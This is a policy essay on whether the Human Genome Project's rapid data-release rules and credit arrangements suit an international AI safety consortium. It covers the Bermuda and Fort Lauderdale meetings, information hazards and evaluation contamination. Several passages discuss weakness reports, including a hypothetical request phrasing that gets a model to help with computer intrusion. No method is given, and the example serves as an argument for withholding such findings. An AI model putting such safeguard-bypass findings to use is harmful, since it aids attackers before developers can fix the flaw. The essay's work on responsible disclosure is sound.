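# Information-sharing rules for an international AI safety research consortium: what the Human Genome Project can and cannot teach

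## The genome project and the idea of a consortium for AI safety

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international research programme that ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first reference sequence of human DNA. Its laboratories put their data online, free for anyone to use, well before journal articles about the data appeared. They did so while a private company, Celera, raced them to the same goal.

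AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Several authors have proposed that laboratories and funders from different countries pursue it together as a consortium, with one research programme and shared rules. At least one writer has presented the Human Genome Project as the example to follow for international work on AI. How well that example fits depends largely on what the members would have to share.

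### The Human Genome Project

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means working out their order. The human genome, a person's full set of DNA, has about three billion pairs of bases, and the machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred bases at a time. Laboratories therefore read many short, overlapping pieces, and computers matched the overlaps to build longer continuous stretches, called assemblies. The assemblies then had to be joined into whole chromosomes, a step the planners had given too little thought. Green, Watson and Collins recall in *Twenty-five years of big biology* that thousands of segments, each 100,000 to 300,000 bases long, still had to be joined by computer, and that a small group of specialists did so within months.

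More than 2,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project. *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), puts the cost at roughly $3 billion and lists 20 universities and research centres in the group that sequenced the human genome, located in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China. These six countries are usually considered the project's members, but some 18 countries took part in the wider effort, according to *Research Goals* from the US Department of Energy, one of the project's funders. Funding was far more concentrated. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

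The project's June 2000 draft covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The April 2003 version covered 92% and had fewer than 400 gaps, and a different consortium did not fill in the rest until 2022. The laboratories shared their sequence while it was still rough. They practised pre-publication release, which means making data or results available before a journal article about them appears. The Bermuda Principles, which the project adopted in February 1996, called for laboratories to put new human sequence in a public database, preferably every day. Three such databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchanged new entries daily so that each held the same collection, which anyone could search and copy.

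Biologists wanted this because a team looking for the cause of an inherited disease can compare its patients' DNA with the reference, and a drug company can look up the gene for a protein it hopes to block. Neither use prevents others from using the same data. The reference is of very little use to an attacker, because it describes what human beings have in common and contains no instructions for hurting them.

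The fears of the time were mostly about privacy, especially about insurers and employers using genetic information against people. The project protected its donors by keeping them anonymous, so anyone who downloaded the sequence could learn a great deal about human biology without learning whose DNA it was. It recruited volunteers, most of them in Buffalo, New York, and assembled the sequence from the DNA of 20 people, with about 70% coming from one person.

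### What AI safety research produces

AI safety research has no single product like a genome sequence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes in it the study of how reliable a model is and what dangerous things it can do, training methods that reduce bad behaviour, and ways to run a model safely, such as monitoring and plans for accidents. The results differ in who can use them and for what, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

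A safety method is a technique for making or keeping a model safe. One example is training a model to admit that it does not know a date instead of inventing one.

Test material is the questions, tasks and scoring rules that make up an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One example is a set of two hundred questions about towns that do not exist, written to see whether a model makes up answers. Such material easily loses its value as a test, because developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and a model trained on the questions may pass without having the quality being tested. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, connect the wider problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once it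 becomes the target.

A weakness report is evidence that a particular model or safeguard fails. It might show that a homework helper told to give only hints reveals the full solution if a pupil asks three times.

A danger measurement is evidence of how much a model helps people do something seriously harmful, or can do it itself. Reassuring results count too, such as a finding that a small, old model gives a chemistry student no information beyond the textbook.

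Those examples are harmless by design, but many real findings are not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this difference in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, and one of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Such a sequence is the same kind of data as the human genome, but it carries a risk that the human genome does not. Bostrom pointed out that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, while machines for making DNA to order were improving and becoming easier to get.

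An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because a general idea may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of approaches to search through, and a publication that singles out the promising ones makes that search easier.

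AI safety findings can fall under all three headings. A weakness report that includes the exact wording that gets past a safeguard is a data hazard. A report that omits the wording but describes the general trick may still be an idea hazard. A danger measurement can contain no method at all and still draw attention to the model and the type of attack most worth an attacker's time. The developer needs this same information to repair the model, so these findings are dual-use, meaning that people can use them both to protect and to harm.

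Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as if it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. He also thought that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire by drawing attention to it, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings secret. The warning about insiders seems especially apt for AI companies. A report that a company's safeguard has failed is embarrassing as well as hazardous, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is withholding it because of the embarrassment or the hazard.

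Safety methods are often easy to share, but some of them also make models more capable. One example is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the sort they preferred. This can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but it also tends to make it better at following instructions in general. That improvement is worth money to the developer's competitors and useful to anyone with a bad purpose that the training did not cover. The genome project had no real counterpart to this problem, because publishing a DNA sequence did not change the chromosome it described.

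### The proposals of 2023

The idea of a large international AI laboratory predates the current generation of models. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to a talk the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave in Geneva in 2017. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, where member states share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The GCSP notes that the meaning of "CERN for AI" has stayed ambiguous. Some who use the phrase want a public institution to build powerful AI, and others want one that studies safety.

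In 2023, Ho and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described a consortium for AI safety called the "AI Safety Project". It would have its own computing power and engineers, recruit leading experts, and get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. Governments would not have to run it. Ho and colleagues expected the United States and Britain to take the lead with AI companies and civil society groups, and thought membership should broaden in the long run so that developers around the world would recognise the results and use them.

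Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a new institution might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most capable models, where researchers can best see what needs fixing. Joint appointments could reduce this risk. Access was the harder problem, because people who study a model closely may be able to copy it or learn how to build another, which would hurt the owner's business and could spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting membership, keeping some information in separate compartments, and giving researchers only as much access as their work requires. Someone who writes evaluations can usually work by sending the model questions and reading the replies, but a researcher who wants to examine its internal workings needs the model itself, though perhaps not the newest one.

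The likeness to the genome project weakens here because the genome laboratories produced the data they released, while an AI safety consortium would mostly study systems owned by others. Chatham House, the British policy institute, raised the same point in an essay on the CERN idea, arguing that a safety institution would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and so would depend on companies for information about them. A release rule can bind only those who hold the data, so the companies would have to accept it too, or at least agree to let others publish what they find.

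The same year, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an evaluation consortium with a narrower purpose. It would bring AI developers together with outside evaluators, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, including on which evaluators were competent. They worried that most existing evaluators had close ties to the companies whose models they tested, and that developers free to choose their own evaluators would tend to choose lenient ones. They also complained that evaluators had no good way to share their findings. Evaluators learned of dangerous capabilities through personal contacts, academic papers, or lucky searches of preprints.

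The two proposals differ on sharing. Ho and colleagues wrote in a footnote that "safety-relevant insights should be publicized for international use", while commercially valuable innovations could be owned collectively by the members or licensed to them cheaply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted evaluators who discover a dangerous capability in a frontier model, meaning a model among the most capable of its time, to tell other evaluators and frontier developers quickly. They compared this to how security researchers share news of unfixed software flaws. Telling developers quickly matters because they might have to act together, for example by pausing work on any model likely to have the same capability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggested, in a footnote, having both private and public channels because security and transparency conflict. That brief suggestion addresses the conflict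 more directly than a general duty to publish does.

No consortium of either design had come to light by early December 2026, though there were several related efforts. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for common measurements and incident reporting, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a joint industry plan. Supporters of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, endorse the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The closest effort to a joint laboratory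 is a European one, which has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is planned to start in the second quarter of 2027. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is meant to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, so it is more an industrial project than a safety one.

### The genome project as a model for AI

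Lilian Coral made the fullest case for borrowing from the genome project in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024. She thought that comparing AI with nuclear weapons had done harm because it encouraged governments to hoard the technology and compete for supremacy. Genetics was a better precedent, in her view, because countries had developed it together and shared the results even though it too had frightened people.

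She concluded from the genome project that the United States could lead and still cooperate. She wanted governments and industry to hold a meeting like the one in Bermuda and agree on rules for releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and for keeping them open. Public money should pay for the work, she argued, with a share for ethics, as the genome project had set aside up to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. By her figures, Congress invested $3.8 billion in the genome project between 1988 and 2003, and the economic impact came to $796 billion. Her main goal was an open, public language model for civic institutions. She thought the US AI Safety Institute was too narrow a start because it dealt only with safety and risk.

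Coral acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, since AI work has no endpoint like a completed genome and much of the technology was already in circulation. Her account also understates the conflict in the genome project's history. She calls Celera's programme complementary, though it was a rival, and says governments agreed to release all sequence data within 24 hours. Green and colleagues attribute that agreement to the heads of the main research groups, and Maxson Jones and colleagues found that Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to policies that conflicted with it.

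The larger problem is that some safety findings are dangerous to publish. Suppose a laboratory discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets a widely used model to help people break into computer systems, which it would normally refuse to do. Under a one-day rule, the method would be public before the developer had much chance to fix the model, and any user could try it immediately. A genome laboratory that released a faulty sequence too early caused some annoyance and corrected it later, but a published attack method cannot be made secret again.

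This objection is an argument against applying one rule to everything. It gives no reason to hold back the training routine that teaches a model to admit ignorance, and it does not weaken some of the genome scientists' reasons for sharing so fast. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace daily release to the practical need to check quality and coordinate work between laboratories. That need requires consortium members to see one another's results promptly, but does not by itself require that everyone else see them.

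The genome project's leaders had to decide when laboratories must release their data, and who would get the credit when anyone could download a sequence, analyse it and publish before the people who had produced it. They also had to deal with a commercial rival that was free to use everything they released. Finally, they had to decide which countries could take part and on what terms, when one American agency and one British charity were paying for nine-tenths of the human sequencing.

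## The Bermuda rules: releasing DNA sequence within a day

In the early years of the Human Genome Project, its two American funders, the NIH and the Department of Energy, gave their laboratories six months to put new maps and sequence in a public database. Maxson Jones and colleagues date this policy to 1992, while the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Reaffirmation and Extension of NHGRI Rapid Data Release Policies* (2003) dates it to 1991. The funders explained that researchers needed time to check their data and to get some scientific advantage from their own work. They also thought that some results might need patents before anyone would turn them into products. Laboratories put up little resistance when the NIH enforced the rule.

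Even this was more open than human genetics in general. Finding the gene behind an inherited disease could take up to ten years, and a team that came second gained little from its work. Rivals therefore kept data, materials and techniques from one another, sometimes even after publishing.

### Sharing among the worm laboratories

The idea of daily release came from biologists who studied a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Sydney Brenner had chosen it in the 1960s, at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, because it was small, grew quickly and was easy to keep. His colleagues and former students divided up the animal by its anatomy, so one group might study muscle and another nerves. They shared results before publication, often through a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Many of their projects took years to reach a journal, and without this sharing, laboratories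 would have repeated one another's work. The Cambridge laboratory's funders rarely pressed it for quick papers, but students finishing a doctorate and researchers hoping for a permanent post elsewhere were less happy with the arrangement because they needed to publish.

John Sulston, one of the Cambridge group, began mapping the worm's DNA in 1983, and Robert Waterston's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis soon joined him. Computer networks could not yet carry much data, so at first Sulston sent out copies of the map on magnetic tape, sometimes a month or more after the work was done.

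When the two laboratories moved on to sequencing, they at first released only finished sequence, in which people had closed the gaps and corrected the errors left by the computer. Finishing was slow, but Sulston and Waterston did not want colleagues to build on mistakes. They changed their minds after the biologist Phil Green developed two programs: phred, which scored the reliability of each base, and phrap, which produced better assemblies than earlier programs had. By early 1994 the laboratories would give unfinished worm sequence to colleagues who asked for it. Late that year they began posting it on their own sites as they produced it, along with unfinished human sequence. Sulston told Waterston that an absolute rule of immediate release would help them win other scientists' trust.

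By then Sulston was director of the Sanger Centre, a large sequencing laboratory near Cambridge that the Wellcome Trust had set up in 1993. The Trust paid for his work on human DNA but had refused to pay for his work on the worm, because it saw no obvious medical use for it. The worm's lack of commercial interest had made sharing easier. Human genes could be worth a great deal of money, so it was far from certain that the worm biologists' habit of sharing would carry over to human sequencing.

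### The meeting in February 1996

In *The Common Thread* (2002), Sulston described human sequencing in 1995 as pretty chaotic. Laboratories were repeating one another's work and crowding into regions thought to contain genes for cancer and other major diseases. They had not agreed whether or how to share the results. He, Waterston and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust decided that the people doing the work should meet. The Trust paid for the meeting and chose Bermuda as a fairly neutral place, since it was British territory but close to the United States.

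The meeting ran from 25 to 28 February 1996 at the Hamilton Princess Hotel. About 50 scientists attended, according to Human Genome News' *International Large-Scale Sequencing Meeting* (1996), and almost every major sequencing centre in the world sent someone. About 99% of the human genome had yet to be sequenced. Delegates brought lists of the regions they meant to work on and spent part of the meeting sorting out the overlaps. Sulston thought it was healthy for laboratories to compare their output, because those that had sequenced a few thousand bases could no longer call themselves major players.

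In the last session Waterston led the discussion while Sulston wrote on a whiteboard, rubbing out words as people objected. The final version had three points:

- "Automate release of sequence assemblies > 1kb (preferably daily)".
- Submit finished, annotated sequence immediately. Annotation means notes on what the sequence contains, such as known genes.
- Aim to put all the sequence in the public domain, for both research and development, so that society gets the most benefit from it.

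The "1kb" in the first point means 1,000 bases, the shortest assembly that Sulston and Waterston thought likely to be accurate. Each laboratory would post unfinished assemblies on its own website, because the public databases did not yet accept them, and would submit finished sequence to the databases.

Sulston asked for a show of hands and was amazed when everyone seemed to agree. Human Genome News reported a unanimous vote. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's genome centre, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Delegates voted as individuals, and many had no authority to commit the organisations that paid them.

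The published text was weaker than what had been written on the whiteboard. The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of genome scientists, issued a summary that survives in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. In it, HUGO asked for the release of assemblies "as soon as possible" and mentioned automatic daily release only "in some centres". Mark Guyer, an NIH official who had attended the meeting, wrote afterwards that weekly release might be enough. Later accounts have tended to simplify this. For example, yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?* presents a 24-hour limit as something everyone agreed in 1996.

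A year later, in April 1997, the NIH's genome institute set a firm limit, but only for the large sequencing centres it funded. It called on them to release assemblies of 2,000 bases or more within 24 hours. The Bermuda group met again in 1997 and 1998, and much of what made the rule workable came from those meetings.

### Why release so early?

The supporters of daily release had four main reasons. The two practical ones, quality and coordination, came straight from the worm laboratories.

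If a laboratory posts its assemblies every night, other people can find its mistakes while there is still time to fix them. Neighbouring pieces of a chromosome overlap, so a group working on the next piece could compare the shared part. Software could also compare an assembly with the raw reads behind it and show where they disagreed. One delegate objected that nightly release would make it "infinitely obvious" when something had gone wrong in the past two weeks, but that same visibility allowed others to check the work.

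Early release also saved money by preventing two laboratories from doing the same work. Journals were too slow to prevent this, because another laboratory could sequence the same region before an article appeared. According to the official report of the 1998 meeting (National Human Genome Research Institute, 2012), participants expected sequencing to keep costing about 50 cents a base for the next three years. At that price, sequencing a million bases twice would waste half a million dollars.

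Patents were the third reason. A patent has to cover something new, so patent offices compare each application with what is already public, known as prior art. In 1991 Craig Venter, Mark Adams and their colleagues at the NIH sequenced fragments of hundreds of genes active in the human brain. The NIH applied for patents on the fragments and on the full genes they came from, although nobody knew what many of those genes did. The US patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, and the NIH later gave up, but several companies had started filing their own. Researchers feared that studying a gene would soon require permission from several owners of its pieces.

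Some drug companies shared this fear. Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to produce gene fragments and make them public within 48 hours, and by August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck gave up any special access to the data, but public release made it much harder for smaller companies to own the raw information that Merck's scientists needed. The Bermuda Principles extended this tactic to the whole genome.

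The Bermuda rules did not ban gene patents. A scientist or company that used the public sequence to work out what a gene did could still apply for a patent in the United States, and many of the delegates wanted this. Early release had also recently failed to keep the breast cancer gene BRCA2 out of private hands. Mike Stratton's team at the Institute of Cancer Research in England was racing Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, to find the gene. Stratton agreed to let the Sanger Centre and Washington University sequence the region and publish the result at once, although Myriad could use it too. The sequence became public on 23 November 1995 and helped Stratton's team find the gene quickly. Within two weeks they had confirmed one mutation and found five more. Myriad applied for a patent on the gene the day before the team's article came out. Sulston believed that the company had heard enough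 about the discovery to locate the gene itself.

The last reason was fairness. Large centres were receiving a great deal of public and charitable money, and a centre that could study its own sequence for six months before releasing it could have worked on the interesting genes before anyone else. According to the U.S. Department of Energy text, the principles were meant to stop such centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control" of the human sequence. With prompt release, the Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis could search the new data every night for genes active in nerve cells. The rule also kept the sequencers sequencing rather than stopping to study the genes they found. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, said that they had to "sequence blind", releasing each day's data even if it contained one of the most exciting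 genes in the genome.

None of these reasons required release within exactly one day. Projects mapping mouse and human DNA had recently moved from 90-day to 30-day release, and the project to sequence *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, had adopted a three-month limit. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was one of several schedules that could have served the Human Genome Project. Perhaps the main advantage of the one-day limit was that it left almost no time for a laboratory to look for valuable genes before release, or for anyone to negotiate an exception.

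### The objection to unchecked data

Maynard Olson, a University of Washington geneticist who had done much of the early work on mapping yeast DNA, stayed away from Bermuda in protest because he knew roughly what Sulston and Waterston would propose. He favored open data and had no plans to patent anything, but he told Waterston that no scientist should have to release raw data in real time. He also resented that a technical question had become a moral one. He later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly or whether the technician knew how to do the work.

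Venter and Adams, by then at The Institute for Genomic Research, a non-profit laboratory in Maryland, made a related case in *Science*. They thought scientists should be cautious about using or releasing data that neither reviewers nor the producers had examined thoroughly. They did not mind centres choosing to release data every night, but they objected to making every laboratory do so, since a routine that suited the largest centres might not suit a small one. Several people at the meeting had similar worries. One asked what harm there was in taking another week to finish a piece, and said there was already enough "sloppy stuff" in circulation.

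Sulston and his colleague David Bentley replied that daily release was a "prerelease", which people could use or ignore and which did not affect the quality of the finished data. The Sanger Centre attached a warning to its unfinished sequence that it was incomplete, might contain errors and might even come from a different part of the genome than the one on the label. Finished sequence went to a different place, and when GenBank, the American public database, agreed to accept unfinished sequence in 1997 or 1998, it created a separate division for it.

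This was a good answer to the fear that users would mistake rough data for reliable data. The worm biologists had also found that colleagues were grateful for rough sequence, because gene hunters could often recognise what they were looking for despite the gaps. It was a weaker answer to Olson, who was also thinking about the laboratories. Nightly release required reliable machines and good software, and smaller centres had less of both. Years later he contrasted an ideal world in which data flowed smoothly with the real one, in which technicians got sick and computers broke down.

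### Claims, accuracy and money

The Bermuda delegates also set up a public website, the Human Sequencing and Mapping Index, where each centre announced which regions it planned to sequence, because a rule about release would not by itself have stopped laboratories from competing for the same stretch of DNA. The index linked to each centre's own site for details.

Announcing a plan takes little effort, however, so a laboratory could have reserved half a chromosome and then sequenced very little of it. The 1997 meeting limited each claim to a year and required it to cover at least a million bases. A centre's claims could total at most about three times the sequence it had released in the preceding year. Mapping a region did not automatically give a laboratory the right to sequence it.

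The figures in the 1998 report suggest that some such limit was needed. Thirteen centres had together predicted finishing 156 million bases in the previous year, but they finished 75 million. The Sanger Centre finished 21.4 million of a predicted 35 million, Washington University 19.7 million of 24 million, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts 6.9 million of 20 million, and Stanford 350,000 of 5 million.

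Even so, participants moved to loosen the limits in 1998. Several thought the cap was too restrictive while laboratories were expanding so fast. The larger centres were also now mapping entire chromosomes, and they had to start mapping long before they could sequence. The group decided to treat entries in the index as "expressions of interest rather than exclusive claims", and to list mapping plans separately from sequencing plans. It would use its regular meetings to ask whether centres had done what they said they would.

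To compare output, the laboratories also had to agree on what counted as finished sequence. In 1997 they settled on no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most sequence. This definition immediately cut the Whitehead Institute's total for February 1997 from 2.1 million bases to 80,000, because the rest was still in progress, and the Joint Genome Institute's from 4 million to 960,000.

The laboratories checked one another's accuracy by exchanging raw data. A second centre would reassemble the reads and compare its result with the sequence the first had put in the database. In 1997 they planned to send each set of data to two centres, in the hope that the two would compete to find errors. By the 1998 meeting, American centres had completed two rounds of checks. Most of the samples met the standard, and the groups whose work fell short reanalysed it. The checks also showed that some errors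 arose before sequencing began, because the bacteria that laboratories used to copy human DNA had lost parts of it. Participants agreed to hold an international round next, and planned to complete it in time for the American genome institute's review of new grant applications.

Much of the rules' force came from funders. The Wellcome Trust made the Bermuda Principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996, and in April of that year the NIH's genome centre added a version to its own grant conditions. Sulston quotes Morgan's summary of the funders' message to scientists: "We ain't going to fund you if you don't come on side."

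Centres also faced social pressure. Everyone's output was visible online, and once a year each centre had to account for its performance in front of the others. Branscomb called this "punishment by public humiliation". Waterston remembered that a laboratory's unreleased sequence did not count towards the project.

### What the laboratories actually did

In January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre was the largest sequencing centre in the world. It posted its unfinished data once a week, while Waterston's laboratory posted every night. The Sanger Centre's director was about to propose that everyone else release data daily.

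Other centres were much slower, and in 1997 some released data only once a quarter, for technical reasons. The National Human Genome Research Institute's 1998 report states that some American centres had still not fully complied, though they were taking steps to do so. It describes most American, British and German centres as "achieving or aspiring to" immediate release, a phrase that could cover a wide range of behaviour. Funders in several other countries had policies that conflicted with the rule. Even the institute's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (May 1998) presents the 24-hour limit for unfinished data as a suggestion from the meetings. Daily release became more practical in 1999, when the project concentrated its work in five large centres.

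Maxson Jones and colleagues call the daily standard partly aspirational, which seems right. The centres came much closer to meeting the larger aim of releasing data before publication. By February 1998 they had finished 116 million bases and put about 108 million of them, or 93%, in the public databases. A laboratory that missed the daily target by a week or a month still released its data much sooner than the old six-month rule required.

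The funders had less control over patents. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses the first right to patent inventions they make with federal money. Congress passed it to help turn publicly funded discoveries into products. Elke Jordan, the deputy director of the NIH's genome centre, told *Science* in 1996 that neither the NIH nor the Department of Energy could legally stop researchers or their institutions from applying for patents. The Act lets an agency withhold these rights from its grantees by declaring exceptional circumstances, but the NIH never did this for the genome project.

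The NIH relied on persuasion instead. In its grant policy of April 1996, it acknowledged the grantees' rights but said that raw human sequence was inappropriate material for a patent unless someone had shown its biological function. It added that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of such sequence. The laboratories appear to have complied. The NIH was also free to require prompt release, which helped because it destroyed the novelty that a later applicant would need. American law still allowed applicants to file within a year of publication, but few people could work out the function of thousands of unfamiliar genes in that time.

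### The conditions behind the rule

The Bermuda Principles suited the genome project for reasons that may not apply to other research. All the laboratories were producing the same kind of data, so a computer could apply the rule, putting each assembly online if it was long enough. But by the late 1990s, some projects were sequencing random fragments of a whole genome and assembling them only near the end, so a rule about assemblies would have delayed release for a long time. In December 2000, the National Human Genome Research Institute added a requirement to release the raw reads every week.

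Checking the data also took less work than producing it. Software could score every base, and another laboratory could repeat an assembly from the same reads without sequencing anything again. Public databases already existed and had users. GenBank dated from 1982, so the project only had to get it to accept rougher data.

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust provided most of the money, and both wanted DNA sequence released within a day. Maxson Jones and colleagues judge that the two could have sequenced the entire genome without other partners. A laboratory or government that disliked the rule therefore had little to bargain with.

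Finally, the data posed little danger, so it was reasonable to publish all of it automatically overnight. Participants at Bermuda argued about errors, patents, workload and who would benefit.

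## Credit for scientists who release data before publishing

The Bermuda Principles settled when laboratories should release human DNA sequence, but not who could publish the first article about it. Maxson Jones and colleagues call journal articles the "hallmark currency of scientific credit", and biologists need them to get jobs and grants. If a laboratory posted its data every night, someone else could download the sequence and publish that article first.

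Lee Rowen and Leroy Hood, two biologists in Seattle, ran into this problem in 2000. They had directed the sequencing of about 1.5 million bases of mouse DNA that contain many immune system genes. Before they published their own article, the journal *Immunology Today* printed two reviews based on the genes in their sequence. A footnote to a table credited Rowen and her colleagues with most of the data.

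Later that year, Rowen, Wong and colleagues explained in *Publication rights in the era of open data release policies* why such a note was not enough. People who used unpublished sequence could thank the centre that produced it or cite its accession number, the number a database gives each entry, but neither did much for the careers of the people who had done the sequencing. *Nature* had announced that it did not count a database entry as a prior publication. This let producers publish their own article later, but it also meant the entry itself earned them little credit.

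Accuracy was a concern too. Producers often treated their data as preliminary until they had published an article about it, so an outsider who published first might rely on sequence the producers still meant to correct.

Scientists had usually settled credit for unpublished data through courtesy. An outsider would write to the producers, and they might agree on joint authorship or on two articles in the same issue. Rowen and colleagues thought the web was weakening this habit, because people could now take data from a site without contacting those who had produced it. Laboratories sequencing the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness were already in a public dispute with outsiders who wanted to publish analyses of their preliminary data. One malaria centre had posted a notice on its website asking people not to publish analyses of whole chromosomes without permission, but only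 a journal's editors and reviewers could enforce it.

Keeping the data private would have avoided these disputes, but it would also have hindered other scientists' research. In *The Ethical Use of Unpublished DNA Sequences*, Hyman estimated that hundreds of scientists per genome project used public but unpublished sequence to plan their experiments or interpret their results. Hyman had worked on the malaria genome and hoped that early release would speed up the search for drugs.

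### Reserving the first large analysis

Rowen and colleagues took their model from astronomy. Scientists who helped build instruments for the Hubble Space Telescope received a guaranteed amount of observing time. They announced what they planned to observe, and other astronomers could not propose the same observations. After observing, the instrument scientists had a private period to analyse the data and publish.

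Nobody could control what people did with DNA sequence that was already online, so the proposal relied on journals, which could control what they printed. Producers who wanted to reserve an article would tag their database entry and add the article's likely title and a short abstract. Until that article was published, anyone else who wanted to publish a similar analysis would have to send the journal a permission form from the producers.

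The proposal applied only to analyses that used data from a small number of producers, because a study comparing many species would otherwise need too many permissions. It also applied only to questions that the producers could reasonably have planned to answer. They could reserve a description of all the genes in an organism, which was an obvious article to write, but not an unexpected discovery, such as the finding that bacteria commonly pick up genes from other species.

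Rowen and colleagues admitted that the boundaries were vague and that disputes were inevitable. Some producers would claim too much or take too long to publish. They wanted editors to settle such cases. They thought all the journals would have to adopt the same policy, since otherwise an editor could argue that a rival would print the article anyway. Their best argument was that the sequence would lead to thousands of articles, so the scientific community could spare a few for the people who had produced it.

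When the National Human Genome Research Institute began to require weekly release of raw reads in December 2000, it adopted a simpler rule along these lines and let its centres attach a statement about publication. Scientists could use the unpublished reads for any purpose except publishing an assembly of the complete genome, or another large-scale analysis, before the producers' first article. Someone who found a single interesting gene could publish immediately.

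This restriction attracted little attention until early 2002, when scientists began to argue about whether there should be any limit on the use of whole-genome assemblies in the public databases. One dispute that February was over unpublished sequence from *Giardia*, a waterborne parasite that causes diarrhoea, which Mitchell Sogin of the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts had posted. Hyman Hartman of MIT and Alexei Fedorov of Harvard used it in an article on the origin of complex cells in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to LabOnline's *Stoush demonstrates need to discuss data sharing* (2002), Sogin said that Hartman had carried out a large-scale analysis without consulting him about the accuracy of the data. Hartman said that he had kept Sogin informed for almost a year and that Sogin had not taken him seriously.

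Hartman and Fedorov had cited Sogin's work many times, but citations could not settle the dispute, which was about who should publish first. Sogin asked the journal to change the article. Its editor-in-chief, Nicholas Cozzarelli, refused because he thought Sogin was inviting people to use his results and then trying to stop them from publishing. "Who gave him that right?" he asked. Sogin temporarily closed his website, leaving everyone else without the data, and rewrote its data policy.

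### The Fort Lauderdale meeting

The Wellcome Trust brought the two sides together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on 14 and 15 January 2003. About 40 people came, including sequence producers, computational biologists who used the data, database staff and journal editors. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) records what they recommended.

They defined a community resource project as one "specifically devised and implemented" to create data or materials whose main use will be as a resource for the broad scientific community. The Human Genome Project and a project to sequence the mouse genome were examples. Such projects should release their data immediately. For research with other main goals, early release would remain largely voluntary.

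The participants then divided the duties among funders, data producers and users. Funders should make free release a condition of their grants and pay for the databases. They should also give producers enough money to analyse their own data, which would help them finish their articles before others did. Producers should release good data without restriction and, where feasible, publish a Project Description at the start. This new kind of article would set out the data and analyses they planned, usually with a timetable, and give users something to cite before the main article appeared. Users should cite the source of the data and respect the producers' interest in publishing a major article about it.

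Users were still free to use the data "in any creative way". The participants wrote that they could not guarantee producers the first article without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. They acknowledged that some users would behave badly and said producers had to accept this as a "necessary risk". A month later, the National Human Genome Research Institute proposed to do the same by replacing the reservation of 2000 with unrestricted release to everyone.

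The meeting therefore gave producers less formal protection than they had before, and more support from their funders. The 2003 text contains a request that users respect the producers' wish to be the first to analyse their complete data sets, but it does not give producers a right to be first. People have often remembered this differently. NHGRI's *Prepublication Data Sharing* (2009) describes the Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale guidelines as reserving that right for sequencing centres.

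### One chromosome and two outsiders

Suppose a sequencing centre begins work on a chromosome and publishes a Project Description, which announces a planned article on the complete chromosome. It posts the sequence as it goes. A researcher who studies inherited deafness searches the data and finds a gene that causes the condition. A computational biologist downloads the whole chromosome and writes an article describing all its genes.

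Under the 2003 terms, the deafness researcher may publish immediately. She should cite the Project Description and acknowledge the centre, but she does not need its permission, and her article does not address the centre's main subject.

The computational biologist may publish too, because the data can be used without restriction. However, he has written the article that the centre said it would write. Good manners require him to take the centre's plans into account, most obviously by contacting the centre to agree on timing. He might wait for the centre to finish, or they might publish together.

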